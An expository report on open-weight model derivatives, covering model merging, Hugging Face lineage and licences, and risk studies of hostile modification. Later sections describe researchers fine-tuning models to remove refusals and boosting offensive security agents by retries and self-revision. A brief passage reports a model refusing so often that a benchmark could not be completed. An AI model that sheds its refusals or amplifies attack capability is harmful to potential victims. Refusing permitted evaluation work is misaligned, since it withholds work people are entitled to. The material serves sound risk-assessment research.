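California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model by an absolute threshold instead of a ratio, as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

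On the estimates above, Composer 2 used about a quarter of that number and Composer 2.5 about two-fifths. Both fall outside the California law, even though Cursor easily exceeds the European threshold for a new provider. Cursor's next model might be covered, because the company says it will use ten times as much total compute, and ten times Composer 2.5's total would be about $4\times10^{26}$.

Adding up the compute prevents a developer from avoiding the law by splitting one large project into a modest pretraining run and a long series of upgrades. It has much less effect on outsiders who build on a very large model, because the law's duties fall on frontier developers, defined as those who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a frontier model. A company that fine-tuned a released model of that size with 1% more compute would be working on a frontier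 model, but on the plain reading of the definition it would not be a frontier developer.

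## Model merging and the spread of derivatives on Hugging Face

Cursor and Harvey spent heavily on training and kept the resulting weights private. Hugging Face, by contrast, hosts derivatives that volunteers, researchers and small companies make on small budgets and that anyone can download for free. Some of these developers do no training and instead use arithmetic to combine the parameters of models that others have fine-tuned, a technique called model merging. Language model merging became popular with MergeKit, free software that includes all the common methods.

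### Combining weights by arithmetic

The simplest method averages two models, weight by weight. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their parameters, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets each model's share. Enthusiasts used this widely on Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, and for a time their merges were more popular than the original model.

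Averaging dilutes whatever each model learned. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed working with the changes instead. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights to get a task vector, which records what the fine-tuning did. Several task vectors can then go back onto the base model, each with its own strength $\lambda_k$:

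$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k\tau_k.$$

Subtracting a task vector can also weaken a behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

Adding vectors causes trouble when two of them push the same weight in opposite directions. TIES, a method that Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TIES-Merging*, deals with this in three steps:

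1. Trim each task vector to its largest changes, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model does about as well with only these.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have that sign, and add the result to the base model.

The table shows the difference when a maths fine-tune and a Japanese fine-tune of the same four-weight model are merged. In this example, TIES keeps the two largest changes from each fine-tune, because 20% of four weights is less than one.

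| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Change from maths training | +0.40 | +0.02 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| Change from Japanese training | +0.01 | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Merge by plain average | 1.205 | 0.71 | −0.45 | 0.195 |
| Merge by adding both task vectors in full | 1.41 | 0.92 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Merge by TIES | 1.40 | 0.90 | −0.70 | 0.20 |

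The plain average halves the most important changes, those to weights 1 and 2. Adding the task vectors preserves them but leaves weight 3 at −0.50, close to its base value, which suits neither skill. TIES keeps the maths model's change to weight 3 because it is larger, and discards the Japanese model's.

DARE, another method, sets a random share $p$ of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to compensate, so if it drops half, it doubles the others. MergeKit users often combine it with TIES.

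### Why models with a common ancestor merge well

All these methods assume that a given weight does roughly the same job in every model being merged. Fine-tunes of one base model meet this assumption because fine-tuning starts from the same weights and usually changes them only a little. Models that started from different random weights do not meet it, even if they have the same design and learned the same task.

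A tiny network shows why. It has two units, and for an input $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = v_1\max(0, w_1x) + v_2\max(0, w_2x).$$

In network A, $w = (1,-1)$ and $v = (1,2)$, so an input of 3 gives 3 and an input of −3 gives 6. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, with $w = (-1,1)$ and $v = (2,1)$, so it gives the same outputs. But the average of the two networks has $w = (0,0)$, so it outputs 0 for every input. Two independent training runs almost never put their units in the same order, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated units.

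Yadav and colleagues cite experiments that fit this account, in which averaging networks could preserve accuracy if they shared the early part of their training but could cause a catastrophic drop if they were trained entirely separately. Researchers have developed methods that reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging, but most merges on Hugging Face avoid the problem by combining fine-tunes of a single popular base model.

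Besides common ancestry, adding task vectors assumes that different skills occupy roughly perpendicular directions in the space of weights, so that moving along one doesn't affect the others, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Ilharco and colleagues found that this was nearly true of their image models, with the largest exceptions among similar tasks. But language models are highly nonlinear, and the survey warns that combined changes can produce behaviour that simple addition doesn't predict.

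Developers can also merge models by stacking layers from one model with layers from another, without averaging their weights. This is sometimes called Frankenmerging. In principle the parent models need not be related, but each layer was trained on the output of the layers before it in its original model, so most random stacks produce nonsense. The merged model also often has more layers than either parent, and so needs more memory.

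### Sakana AI's evolutionary search

Every merging method has settings the user must choose, and most hobbyists chose them by intuition. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used an algorithm to search for good settings instead. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, they aimed to make a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese by merging published models, with no training.

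A team merged three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Shisa Gamma was good at Japanese, and the other two, WizardMath and Abel, were good at maths in English. The recipe combined the merging methods TIES and DARE and had two settings per model, one for the strength of its changes to Mistral-7B and one for the share of those changes to keep. The team searched for the best settings with CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws a batch of recipes at random, scores the merged models, and shifts the next batch towards the settings that scored best. It tried 1,000 recipes on 1,069 school maths problems that the team had translated into Japanese.

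The final test used 250 other problems. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Size (billion parameters) | Maths in Japanese | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 7 | 2.0% | 55.7 |
| Shisa Gamma | 7 | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 7 | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Abel | 7 | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Merged weights | 7 | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Stacked layers | 10 | 36.4% | 53.2 |
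| Merged weights, then stacked layers | 10 | 55.2% | 66.2 |
| Best of three 70-billion-parameter models | 70 | 18.0% | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | Not published | 50.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (closed) | Not published | 78.8% | Not tested |

The merged 7-billion-parameter model solved 130 of the 250 problems, compared with 75 for the best of its parents. It also beat all three parents on general Japanese. Adding stacked layers raised the total to 138, a gain small enough to be chance, but made the model larger and worse at general Japanese.

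The search made a large difference. With the standard settings from a popular guide, merging the same three models scored 4.4% using TIES and 35.2% using TIES with DARE. The usual way of stacking layers scored 0%. The search still worked when the team added eight irrelevant fine-tunes, including models for German, Arabic and biomedicine. The score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%, which was still above every parent. (These runs started from 50.0% because they used a slightly different recipe.) The method also worked on two 13-billion-parameter models, which scored 13.2% and 8.0% separately and 31.2% merged.

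Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each parent on the 1,069 problems. The best result was 43.2%, and this model's general Japanese dropped below that of every parent. They conclude that fine-tuning needs more data and makes a model forget more. The comparison is less one-sided if it includes compute. Assuming about 300 tokens per problem, the search generated or read some 320 million tokens, which at two operations per parameter comes to

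$$2 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (3.2\times10^{8}) \approx 4.5\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

One fine-tuning run, with three passes over the problems, would need only about $4\times10^{16}$. The search therefore used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the training it beat. That is still a small amount, less than half of what Toolformer's fine-tuning used, but merging avoids it only when the recipe is already known. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Rome, describes a version of the search that uses methods from exam design to estimate each merged model's ability from a small set of questions, which reduces the compute needed for evaluation by up to 50 times.

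WizardMath scores 83.2% on the English version of these problems, so its 18.4% in Japanese reflects trouble with the language rather than with arithmetic. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, Akiba and colleagues found many cases in which the English maths model reasoned correctly but was marked wrong for answering in English, and others in which it misunderstood the question. The merge therefore largely combined two abilities that were already publicly available in separate models. Someone who translated each problem into English might have done as well or better with WizardMath alone, though Akiba and colleagues expect translation to fail on questions that depend on Japanese culture.

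Even so, the experiment is a clear case of published weights becoming more useful without a stronger teacher or any new training. The merged model scored 52% on Japanese maths, higher than any of its parents or the open Japanese models ten times their size. Sakana published it, so anyone whose computer could run Mistral-7B could use it.

The team applied the same method to images, merging Shisa Gamma into the language part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. On a new test with photographs from Japan, the score for overlap with a reference answer rose from 41.1 to 51.2. The merged models have the same faults as the models they were made from, and some of their answers were not logically coherent.

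### What merging gains and loses

Sakana's merge beat its parents on a task that needed both of their skills. When a merged model has to do several separate jobs, it usually does each one worse than the specialist for that job. In Ilharco and colleagues' tests on image models, merging two specialists kept 98.9% of their accuracy, and merging eight kept 91.2%. Text models lost more. In Yadav and colleagues' tests, specialist versions of Google's T5-large averaged 88.8%, but a plain average of their weights scored 59.6% and the best TIES merge scored 76.9%. A single model trained on all the tasks reached 88.1%.

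Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* that a single merged model still often does far worse than specialist models, and that the gap widens as the number of tasks grows. In their vision models, merging the layers that transform each token separately hurt performance most, merging the attention layers (which relate tokens to each other) hurt less, and merging the normalisation layers hardly mattered. They therefore merge only the parts that tolerate it and keep several versions of the rest, with a small network choosing among them for each input. This recovers performance, but the user has to store more weights, which gives up part of the benefit of merging.

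Merging can also restore some of the variety that models' writing tends to lose when developers post-train them to suit human preferences. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) combined the early layers of a post-trained model with the late layers of its pretrained version, trying every possible split. They used 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, and had each write ten answers to each of 500 prompts for each of four tasks.

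At almost every split, the merged model's answers differed more in meaning than the post-trained model's. With Llama 2, translation and summary quality generally rose as more layers came from the post-trained model, so choosing the split means trading variety against quality. In most cases, merging balanced the two better than raising the temperature, the usual setting for making a model's choice of words more random. The quality results for Qwen are harder to interpret. The post-trained Qwen did worse than the pretrained one, probably because the researchers gave it prompts without the formatting it was trained on.

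This trick requires both versions of a model, and the original developer decides whether to release them. Moonshot released both for Kimi K2 but not for K2.5.

### Merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face used to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models by their scores on a fixed set of public benchmarks. By early 2024, merged models dominated it, according to Akiba and colleagues. But a high rank was weak evidence of ability, so this dominance does not show that hobbyists with no training budget were producing the best open models.

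One reason is that people could make many merged models with little compute and submit the best. Suppose 100 merges would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and each is tested on 1,000 questions. Each score will vary by about 1.4 points through luck. If the errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 73.6% without being any better than the rest. Real merges share parents and make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it accumulates when people merge the winners.

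An experiment called Automerger repeatedly picked two of the top 20 models on the leaderboard at random and merged them with a randomly chosen method. Akiba and colleagues predicted that this would produce models fitted to the leaderboard's own tests. Automerger's creator said the aim was more to collect data on merging than to make better models.

The other reason is contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions, or close variants of them, during training. A merged model inherits whatever its parents memorised, and the person who made it may not know. Sakana's researchers ran into this when they first scored their recipes on Japanese translations of the practice problems that accompany the maths benchmark. The scores were unreliable, even in Japanese, because the open maths models had trained on the English originals. The team switched to problems from the test set that were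 not part of their final test.

An outsider usually can't tell whether a developer trained a model on practice problems, which is legitimate, or on test questions, which isn't. WizardMath's and Abel's training data are not public, which is now common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39.8% in 2025.

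Some of the merges' lead may have been real, since combining good fine-tunes of one base can help on a mix of tasks. But in the same data, merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. Part of the fall is probably because the original developers improved their post-training, which left less for a merge of hobbyists' fine-tunes to add. A fall would also be expected if users found that high-ranking merges were no better for their own work.

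### How Hugging Face records derivatives

Anyone uploading a derivative can add a tag to record its parent and whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter (such as a LoRA file), a quantized copy or a merge. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees for all 1.86 million models then on the site. The tags are voluntary, so the trees omit unrecorded relationships. They also show different sizes of one release as separate families.

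One tree in the study starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 147 members across five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, of which 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have descendants. That is typical, since people rarely build on quantized copies or adapters.

Some lines of descent reach nearly 40 generations, but most are short. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, and in 40,922 of these the parent was itself a fine-tune. So about one fine-tune in five built on another fine-tune, and the rest started from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent. Improvements can accumulate from one derivative to the next, but developers usually start from the original release.

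Merges could link these separate efforts, because a merge combines several parent models. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging became common enough, nearly every model on the site might belong to one connected family. At the time of their study, merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative.

### Which models people download

Downloads are far more concentrated than uploads. Longpre and colleagues obtained Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download per user per day. Of the 1.88 million models on the site, only 851,000 had ever reached 200 downloads. A sample of 2,875 of the most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

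Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then shrank as independent users and online communities published thousands of image-model derivatives, and the market became much less concentrated. In 2025 it became more concentrated again. DeepSeek and Qwen models took 14% of the downloads of models less than a year old, and Chinese developers as a whole took 17.1%, ahead of American ones at 15.8%.

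A model can lead in downloads without having the most derivatives. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. Artists make many small adapters for such models, often one for each style.

These records end before the large releases of 2026, including Kimi K3. Even a newer count would miss the coding products built on Kimi models, because companies like Cursor don't upload their weights. K3's size also makes it hard for hobbyists to work with. Averaging two K3 fine-tunes takes only arithmetic, but the files for the two parents alone would exceed 3 terabytes. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as K3.

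### How many derivatives add capability

No one appears to have measured what share of derivatives can do something their base model can't. Tags describe how someone made a model but don't show whether it works better than its base. Documentation becomes less helpful with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have text labeled as automatically generated. Few uploaders report tests comparing the derivative with its base.

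Quantized copies rarely add capability, though they let more people run a model. They make up 13 of the 18 direct derivatives in the Granite family. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, quantized copies rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, when fine-tunes made with adapters and similar lightweight methods accounted for 8.8%. Three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into convenient formats, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025.

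Most fine-tunes and adapters change a model's behaviour, but changes such as a new drawing style or tone of voice barely affect benchmark scores. Ilharco and colleagues ran a small test of how much public derivatives could improve a model's abilities. They found 427 compatible derivatives of T5-base, a Google text model, on Hugging Face, and tried adding each one's task vector to their own models, which they had fine-tuned for four language tasks. Choosing the best derivative for each task raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6, and every task improved, though none by more than 0.8 points. T5 is an old model, and most of the 427 derivatives had nothing to do with the four tasks, so a search among modern derivatives with a relevant skill could do better, as Sakana's did.

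The public capability floor depends on the best available option for each task, so the number of derivatives matters less than it seems to. One good derivative raises the floor for everyone who needs that skill and can find the model. Finding it is hard with two million models, thin documentation and benchmark scores that may be contaminated. Much of what the public could in theory do with old weights may depend on derivatives that almost nobody has tested.

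### How long a base model attracts derivatives

Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest families and found S-shaped curves, in which a family gains derivatives slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. They don't give a typical length for each stage. These ten families are the most successful, so an ordinary release may stop attracting derivatives much sooner.

Models may have a working life of about a year. Longpre and colleagues count a download as a sign of real interest only if the model is less than a year old, reasoning that a better or more efficient version usually arrives well within that time. Later downloads often come from software that fetches an old model automatically. For instance, one widely used program for running models downloads a small 2022 model from Meta whenever its own tests run. The one-year limit is their judgement and isn't based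 on tracking how the use of individual models declines.

A base image model can stay in use longer than a base language model. Between August 2024 and August 2025, two new uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, accounted for 3.5% of all downloads of models created in that period. Newer image models were available by then, but 1.5 is small, and a great many styles and tools exist for it. Language models have less of this advantage, because a fine-tune of an old one competes with new releases that do the same general job better at the same size, as DeepSWE-Preview did with a later Qwen model.

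A base model may still have room to improve after its family levels off, because developers leave when they can gain more from the same effort on a newer model. s1 showed that a technique invented later can still give an older release a large gain, but only if someone wants to apply it.

### Licences that follow the weights

A base model's licence can set terms for everything made from it. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids uses such as generating sexually explicit material. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them. Most of the changes were to looser terms. When derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences without those conditions. Some derivatives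 of models released for non-commercial use also carry the MIT licence, which allows people to sell copies.

A person who fine-tunes a model generally can't grant rights that the original developer withheld, so many of these labels are probably wrong. Laufer and colleagues suggest that demand for open models outweighs the fear of enforcement. Carelessness could produce the same data, because uploaders can pick a familiar licence from a list without reading the parent's. Either way, a company that relies on the label may break terms it has never seen. Merges make this more likely, since a merge of three fine-tunes may carry conditions from each of them and from their common base. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, 31.2% of downloads in 2025 went to models with no documented licence.

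Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets most people make derivatives freely, but it sets separate terms for hosting businesses. A company that sells fine-tuning of K3 counts as a host under the licence, but a volunteer who uploads a K3 merge for others to download does not. The hosting terms therefore affect the services that most outsiders would need to make a derivative of such a large model.

License terms are harder to enforce than to write. Composer 2's link to Kimi K2.5 became known only because users found traces of that model in the product. A merged or heavily retrained model with a new name and no tag naming its parent may leave no such traces, and then neither the licensor nor the people who count derivatives on Hugging Face would know where it came from.

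## Two tests of what a hostile user could add

Most people who publish derivatives want a better coding assistant, a model that does maths in Japanese or a smaller file. The same kinds of changes could help someone prepare a cyberattack, and the original developer can't prevent this once the weights are public. Before a release, developers often count how many harmful requests the model refuses, but a hostile user could change the model afterwards. In 2025, researchers at Princeton University measured how much capability a user could add for less than $36. OpenAI measured how much it could add when acting as an attacker with a million dollars or more.

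### A security agent improved for under $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag puzzles, where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The main benchmark contains 100 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The team dropped 10 that were unsolvable and split the rest into 54 for practice and 36 for testing. With one attempt per puzzle and up to 20 steps, the agent solved 58% of the test puzzles on average.

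The researchers then tried five kinds of change:

- more attempts at each puzzle
- more steps within each attempt
- instructions that the model rewrites after each failure
- fine-tuning on the agent's own successful runs
- a scaffold that the model revises itself.

They allowed no help from experts or from a stronger model, so every gain had to come from the released model and the puzzles' feedback. With eight hours on one H100, about as much compute as s1's fine-tuning took, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from about 21 of the 36 test puzzles to more than 29. Rewriting the instructions gave the largest gain for the compute it used. It took only one extra model reply per attempt and worked better than retrying with the same instructions.

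Part of the gain comes from how the two scores count attempts. The baseline gives the agent one attempt per puzzle, while the higher score counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If the agent had a 58% chance on every puzzle, a second attempt would raise its expected score to $1-0.42^2$, or 82%, a relative gain of 42%. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so the agent needed more than one retry. Still, much of the improvement is probably the kind that Kim and colleagues found with scaffolds, where a model succeeds more reliably at things it could already do.

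Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only 33 runs, which were the successes from running the agent once on the 54 practice puzzles. After five passes over this data, the model beat the original on the test puzzles however many attempts each was allowed. After ten passes, it did better still on its first attempt at the practice puzzles, but its answers had become more alike, so extra attempts helped it less. Revising the scaffold also worked, even though the same 32-billion-parameter model did the revising. Scores varied widely between revisions because the model had only an overall success rate to guide it.

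Each further attempt adds less than the one before. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research in which the share of problems solved within $k$ attempts often follows a curve that can be written as

$$R(k) \approx e^{-a k^{-b}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Suppose the agent solves 58% at the first attempt and $b$ is 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration. It then solves 76% within 4 attempts, 87% within 16 and 93% within 64. Each step costs four times as much as the last and adds 18, 11 and 6 points. Longer attempts also brought shrinking gains, because the agent often got stuck repeating one command. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of competition puzzles, but the team measured the gain from a fixed budget only on the high-school set.

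### Why retries help so much in security

Retrying helps only someone who can tell which attempt worked. In a capture-the-flag puzzle this is immediately clear, because the flag is either right or wrong. Wei and colleagues argue that much real security work is similar, since a person who gets into a protected system knows it. A legal memo has no such check, which is why Harvey needed a second model to grade its practice cases. Software flaws are also worth money to criminals and to companies that pay rewards for reporting them, so heavy spending on inference can pay off.

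The target must also allow retries. An agent can work indefinitely on a program on one's own computer, because the program returns to its original state after every failure. A live service may lock an account or block a visitor after a few failures. Against such a service, an attacker may get only one attempt, and has to improve the agent beforehand on practice tasks that resemble the target. Fine-tuning and scaffold revision both allow this, but they need many test runs, and the team found that they use a lot of compute for the improvement they give. On a small budget, most of the gain came from methods that depend on retrying.

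The 40% is therefore weak evidence about attacks on live, defended systems, but better evidence about work that people can repeat in private, including defenders' searches for flaws in their own software. The test puzzles are also far simpler than a company's network, and with only 36 of them, each is worth almost 3 points. However, the study may understate what real attackers could gain, because they could add web browsing, study the agent's failures themselves or use reinforcement learning, and Wei and colleagues tried none of these.

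### OpenAI as its own attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a near-final version of GPT-OSS-120B before OpenAI published the weights in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective in-house reinforcement learning methods. They made a version that no longer refused requests, so that refusals could not hide its abilities. They then trained it further on biology tasks and, separately, on security puzzles, with a web browser and other tools. OpenAI has not released the modified weights.

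Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a capability as High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. OpenAI had rated its closed model o3 below High in both fields, which made o3 a convenient baseline.

| Fine-tuned GPT-OSS compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
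|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS before the extra training | Much better on many tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error |
| o3 (closed) | One point ahead on one in-house test, behind on the others; similar on average across four outside tests | Behind on puzzles; neither solved any simulated network without hints |
| Other open-weight models | Generally ahead, often narrowly; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on the outside tests | Not compared |

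Most of the biology gain came from ending refusals and from better use of the browser. Neither helped with security, where the original model had never refused and browsing seldom turned up anything useful. The model mostly failed security tasks for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or dropping a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS extensively as an agent, so narrow security training had little left to fix. The team also tried fine-tuning on successful examples and choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step, but neither added more than four points.

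Extra attempts would help, but slowly. Extrapolating from its results, the team estimated that GPT-OSS would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a system, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live one. This matches the Princeton team's distinction between targets that reset and targets that don't.

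The team concluded that the release might add slightly to publicly available biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

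Wallace and colleagues gave extra training to GPT-OSS but not to DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, so they underestimate what an attacker could get from those three models. When they compared GPT-OSS as released, without browsing, another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. If anything, GPT-OSS added less to public capability than its lead in the table suggests.

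OpenAI also did not try training like Cursor's for Composer 2, which began with a long stretch of further pretraining. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets in GPT-OSS's original pretraining, but the model still matched o4-mini, which had no such reduction, on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker would get no quick gains from putting the data back, but they list further pretraining among the things that could have raised the scores.

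### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on the method before it ran the final experiments. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight, plus one that OpenAI partly addressed. The review led OpenAI to improve the study, for example by correcting a biology benchmark that had overestimated performance and rerunning all the models on it. However, OpenAI adopted only two of the six tests that METR proposed adding.

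METR's main unresolved complaint is that OpenAI has never published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it set them. This makes the comparison with o3 less reassuring. By METR's account, o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so a model slightly weaker than o3 might still be close to the threshold, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close.

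The review had limits. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review the text before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did not change. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI's scenario also left out attackers and careless companies with more money than the attacker it imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model and then publishes it for others to build on. Such companies could exist, since Cursor has already spent on this scale for coding. At the H100 rental prices quoted earlier, $10 million buys at most about $1.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP, less than the $1.8\times10^{25}$ that Cursor seems to have put into Composer 2.

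### A cheap attacker and a rich one

On cybersecurity, the Princeton team got a large gain for less than $36. OpenAI got almost none, using a method meant to represent an attacker with tens of thousands of times as much money. Most of the difference comes from how the two tests were set up.

| | Wei and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's compute budget | Under $36 | Seven figures in dollars |
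| Base model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-OSS-120B, already trained extensively as an agent |
| Outside help | None | In-house training methods and specialist data |
| Test puzzles | High-school competition | Professional level |
| Starting score counts | One attempt | Any success in 12 attempts |
| Gain | Over 40% of the starting score | Slight, within the margin of error |

The way of counting matters most, because OpenAI's starting score already included the benefit of 12 attempts, the source of much of the Princeton team's gain. The Princeton agent also had more room to improve because its makers had trained it less for long tasks with tools. OpenAI had already done that training on GPT-OSS, which left less to add, much as with GPT-4 in METR's experiment. In biology, OpenAI's training did improve the scores, so the security result doesn't carry over to every field.

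A hostile user can also get capabilities that they couldn't afford to develop. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into four groups: ordinary users who run what others have made, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose data and compute rival a model developer's. Anyone in the last two groups can publish a modified model, which ordinary users can download for free. A published derivative therefore raises the public capability floor for harmful tasks as well as useful ones.

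A high score on such tests still leaves a user far from carrying out an attack. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says that getting information from a model is a small part of what an attack requires, and that an attacker faces technical, operational and motivational barriers. She also reports that the open-weight models her team tested were quite comparable in capability to frontier models.

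That finding is relevant to OpenAI's argument that GPT-OSS added little to existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each look harmless by this standard but together reach a dangerous level. If every developer is allowed to publish a model 3 points better than the best one available, ten releases could add 30 points without any developer breaking the rule. They therefore recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

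### Tests of 2026 releases

The closest 2026 counterpart to OpenAI's study is Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company fine-tuned its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, among other fields. The modified versions did no better than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release and found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk.

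This test was narrower than OpenAI's because Thinking Machines trained the models only to comply, not to get better at biology or security. The company calls it a study of worst-case capabilities, but the test left out the training that accounted for part of GPT-OSS's gains in biology. The post also gives conclusions without scores, which makes them hard to check. Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines judged the release against what people could already download. It acknowledges that this comparison is not sufficient by itself, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

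The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, an outside group, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the security benchmark with it. These tests did not measure how much more GLM-5.2 could do after further training. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that auditors get full access to open-weight models and test them after adversarial fine-tuning, because ordinary testing of inputs and outputs cannot assess the risks of a modified model.

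### A safety margin for later enhancements

Even a thorough test covers only the enhancements that its designers know about. People can still use those enhancements when new ones appear, so the best result before release is a lower bound on what they may eventually get from the model. Alibaba, for instance, could not have tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with s1's examples, because the reasoning model that wrote them did not yet exist. OpenAI tested GPT-OSS-120B with simple scaffolds in 2025, and in 2026 Kim and colleagues raised the model's scores on simulated phone tasks with automatically written scaffolds. Those tasks are harmless, so the result doesn't show whether better scaffolds would also raise its scores in biology or security.

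In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" for this problem. A developer would take protective measures at a lower capability level than the one it considers dangerous. If $T$ is the dangerous score on some test, $p$ the model's score and $b$ the buffer, the developer acts as soon as

$$p + b \ge T.$$

With a dangerous score of 70 and a buffer of 15, for example, protective measures would begin at 55.

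Nobody has a reliable way to choose the buffer. METR tried to estimate one in a 2024 experiment with GPT-4, and its improvements added 8 points. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gained 30 points on the AIME within about four months of release. A buffer based on METR's figure would have been much too small for the technique behind that gain, but a 30-point buffer on every test would hold back many models that never improve that much.

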